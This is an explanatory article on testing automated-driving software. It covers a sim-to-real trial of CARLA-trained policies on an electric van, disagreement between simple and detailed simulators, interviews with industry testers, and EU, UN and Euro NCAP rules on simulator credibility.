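In *Sim2Real-AD* (April 2026), Huang, Wan and colleagues tested whether a policy that learned from a simulator's perfect information could drive a real vehicle at all. They used an electric Ford E-Transit van at the University of Wisconsin-Madison.

In CARLA, their policies normally receive a view from above, drawn from the simulator's true state. It is a grid of 192 by 192 cells with 14 layers for the road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and so on, and it covers all directions around the car. The van's policy had to work from one front camera. Software labels the pixels of each camera image and projects them onto the ground, which it assumes to be flat. For a camera at height $h$, a point that appears at an angle $\beta$ below the horizon is at a distance

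$$d=\frac{h}{\tan\beta}$$

The van's camera is 1.7 metres above the road, so a point 20 metres ahead appears 4.9 degrees below the horizon. If the van's nose dips by one degree under braking and the software doesn't correct for it, the point seems to be 25 metres away.

The resulting view is crude. In 200 CARLA images, the reconstructed road overlapped with the true road by 35%, measured as shared area over combined area. The overlap was below 1% for vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings. The view reached only about 20 metres ahead.

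Huang and colleagues also had the policy output a path curvature $\kappa$ and a target speed instead of steering and pedal positions. A controller then calculates the steering angle from the wheelbase $L$ as $\arctan(L\kappa)$. For a bend with a radius of 10 metres, this gives about 16 degrees for the CARLA car and 20 degrees for the longer van. If the van used the CARLA car's angle, its turn would have a radius of 12.8 metres.

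The researchers trained each policy in CARLA, first with the new controls and then with the reconstructed view. Adapting the system to the van took about 30 minutes of calibration and no training on real driving data. The policies used the same learning algorithm but different rewards. ChatScene-SAC's reward was hand-designed, while VLM-RL's came partly from a neural network that compared images with phrases such as "clear road" and "collision". DriveVLM-RL added a larger vision-language model that judged risks over several frames. The large models were needed only for training.

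| Policy | CARLA success, true view and original controls | CARLA success, camera view and new controls | Van: following a car | Van: passing an obstacle | Van: stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 27% | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 20% | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| ChatScene-SAC | 63% | 20% | – | – | – |

In CARLA, the camera view and new controls cut every policy's success rate by at least half. ChatScene-SAC had the highest success rate with the true view but tied for the lowest after the change. These results come from only ten routes, run three times each, so small differences are unreliable. For example, DriveVLM-RL's 27% is 8 successes in 30 runs, and VLM-RL's 20% is 6.

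In the stop-sign test on the van, a safety driver had to intervene in 16 of VLM-RL's 20 runs and 4 of DriveVLM-RL's, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The simulator had ranked the two policies correctly, but its results gave little indication of how much safer DriveVLM-RL would be.

DriveVLM-RL succeeded more often on the van than in CARLA because the van's tasks were much easier. The simulated routes had traffic lights, 60 other vehicles and 20 pedestrians, whereas the van did one isolated task at a time and never exceeded 15 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle stops in 1.2 metres from 15 km/h and 14 metres from 50 km/h, so a late detection has much less effect at the van's speed. The simulated and van tests share no scenarios, so their results can't be used in a table comparing simulated and real verdicts.

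The van also had a safety layer that, according to the published procedure, overrode the policy and braked fully if an obstacle came within a set distance. The results therefore reflect the policy and this layer together. All the runs took place on 23 December 2025 on two streets in Madison. Even without these restrictions, 15 successes in 20 runs would be compatible with a true success rate between 51% and 91%. Huang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept.

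DriveVLM-RL was also tested in four CARLA towns not used in its training. It succeeded on at most 10% of the routes, with or without the changes for the van. A policy can therefore drive a real van with a real camera on a simple street and still fail on most routes in an unfamiliar town in the simulator where it was trained.

The paper includes a mathematical guarantee for the transfer. In simplified form, it states that

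$$J_{real}\ge J_{sim}-C_1\epsilon_{seg}-C_2\epsilon_{pid}-\frac{C_3\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $J$ is the total expected reward, with later rewards counting less. The errors $\epsilon_{seg}$ and $\epsilon_{pid}$ come from labelling the images and from controlling the speed, and $\delta$ measures how much the reconstructed views in training differ from those on the road, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policies use $\gamma=0.98$, which multiplies $\delta$ by 2,500. If $C_3$ is about as large as the highest possible reward for one step, the bound becomes useless once $\delta$ exceeds 0.02, because the total reward can't be more than 50 times that amount. The formula is useful for separating the sources of error, but it doesn't guarantee that the van will drive safely.

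### When two simulators disagree

Because tests with real vehicles are slow and expensive, engineers often check one simulator against a more detailed one. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues did this in *SimFusion* (November 2026), running the same scenarios in both kinds of simulator. They tested Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, with a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle cutting in. The simple simulator gave Autoware Mini the true positions of obstacles and moved the car with the bicycle model, while CARLA supplied lidar data and more detailed physics. They also tested FrenetiX, a motion planner from Munich, in the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad and in BeamNG.tech, which models how vehicles deform.

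The same driving software may pass a scenario in a simple simulator and fail it in a detailed one, or the reverse. A paper that uses only one simulator can therefore report a failure that would not occur in the other.

Sorokin and colleagues used this to save computing time. They ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict whether the verdicts for a new scenario would agree. If the classifier predicted agreement with high confidence, they ran the scenario in the simple simulator, which was 1.8 to 4 times as fast. Otherwise they ran it in the detailed one. In the same time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures confirmed by the detailed simulator as a search using only that simulator, and it needed 31% fewer detailed runs.

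No real car took part, so "confirmed" means only that CARLA or BeamNG.tech also reported a failure. Agreement between simulators is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose two simulators each pass 20% of the scenarios that a real car would fail. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass only 4% of those scenarios. But if they share an error, such as modelling dry tyres on a wet road, both will wrongly pass the same 20%, and the second simulator will catch none of the first one's errors. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with a real vehicle.

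If two simulators give different verdicts on a scenario, at least one verdict is wrong for the real car, unless the result varies by chance. Engineers with time for only a few track runs could start with those scenarios. They should also run a random sample of the scenarios in which the simulators agree, because errors that both simulators share can only occur there.

### How companies decide what to simulate

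For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who test or develop automated driving systems. The interviewees worked for nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium, and each interview lasted about an hour.

The interviewees said that the simulator fidelity they needed depended on what they were testing. A simulator that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, sensor effects or the timing of the car's computer. One interviewee explained that software simulation can be enough for some functions but can't expose hardware failures and delays, which require tests with the physical hardware or the whole vehicle.

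This supports using simple testbeds to find faults in a planner, but PDM-Closed's results with real detectors show that passing those tests doesn't validate the car's perception system.

The companies combined simulation with tests on physical hardware, closed tracks and public roads. They didn't always follow a fixed order, and often returned to simulation after changing the software. One interviewee described releasing a system in stages, with a target distance to drive before each one.

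The interviews also revealed a gap that comes from preparing the neural network for the car. Engineers develop the network on powerful computers, then compress and convert it, and one interviewee said it may behave differently afterwards. A simulator that runs the original version can therefore give the wrong verdict even if it reproduces the road perfectly. Interviewees said their companies retest the converted network in simulation.

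Another interviewee described critical failures that occur only occasionally and that engineers can't reproduce under the same conditions. Such failures make simulator verdicts hard to check, because a real vehicle passing a test once doesn't show that the simulator was wrong to predict a failure.

None of the nine had a generally accepted way to decide when a scenario set is complete enough or when a system is "safe enough". The sample is too small to show how common any of these practices are. Song and colleagues already knew seven of the interviewees or reached them through earlier projects, and they relied on the interviewees' accounts without inspecting the companies' tests.

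### What official rules ask of a simulator

A manufacturer that wants to use simulation as safety evidence must first show that the simulator is credible. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles, as adopted in 2022, requires a credibility assessment of the simulation tools. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how closely they reproduce reference data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether the tools suit the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

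According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the United Nations guidelines for assessing automated driving, known as NATM, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. Under the guidelines, manufacturers should also justify any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios in which they validated it. For example, if a manufacturer has compared braking only on dry roads at up to 50 km/h, it needs a further argument before using simulated results for wet roads at 80 km/h. Even on a dry road, the braking distance at 80 km/h is about 2.6 times that at 50 km/h, and simulating a wet road relies on a part of the tyre model that the comparison did not test.

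Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also accepts some virtual tests. Its protocol requires manufacturers to qualify their simulation models and verify results with physical tests, but it allows idealised perception within the specified procedure. A good result under this protocol is therefore evidence of how the car responds to objects it has detected, not of how well it detects them.

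Deciding how many physical comparisons are enough remains difficult. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of its simulated passes would be failures on the road. It would have to draw 299 simulated passes at random and repeat them all physically without a failure, by the same calculation as for untested scenario types. If it chose the scenarios because they were easy to build on a track, the 1% limit would apply only to scenarios of that kind.

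The evidence can also become outdated, because retraining the driving software, replacing a camera or updating the simulator can change which errors matter. Repeating all 299 track runs after every update would remove much of the advantage of simulation, but reusing the old results assumes that the update changed nothing important. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose experiments that would compare full revalidation with a smaller set of targeted tests, counting the track runs the smaller set saves and the changed verdicts it misses.

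Engineers who use somebody else's simulator also need to know how its developers validated it. ASAM, the organisation behind OpenDRIVE, is working on a standard for exchanging information about simulation quality, but had not released it by 20 October 2026.
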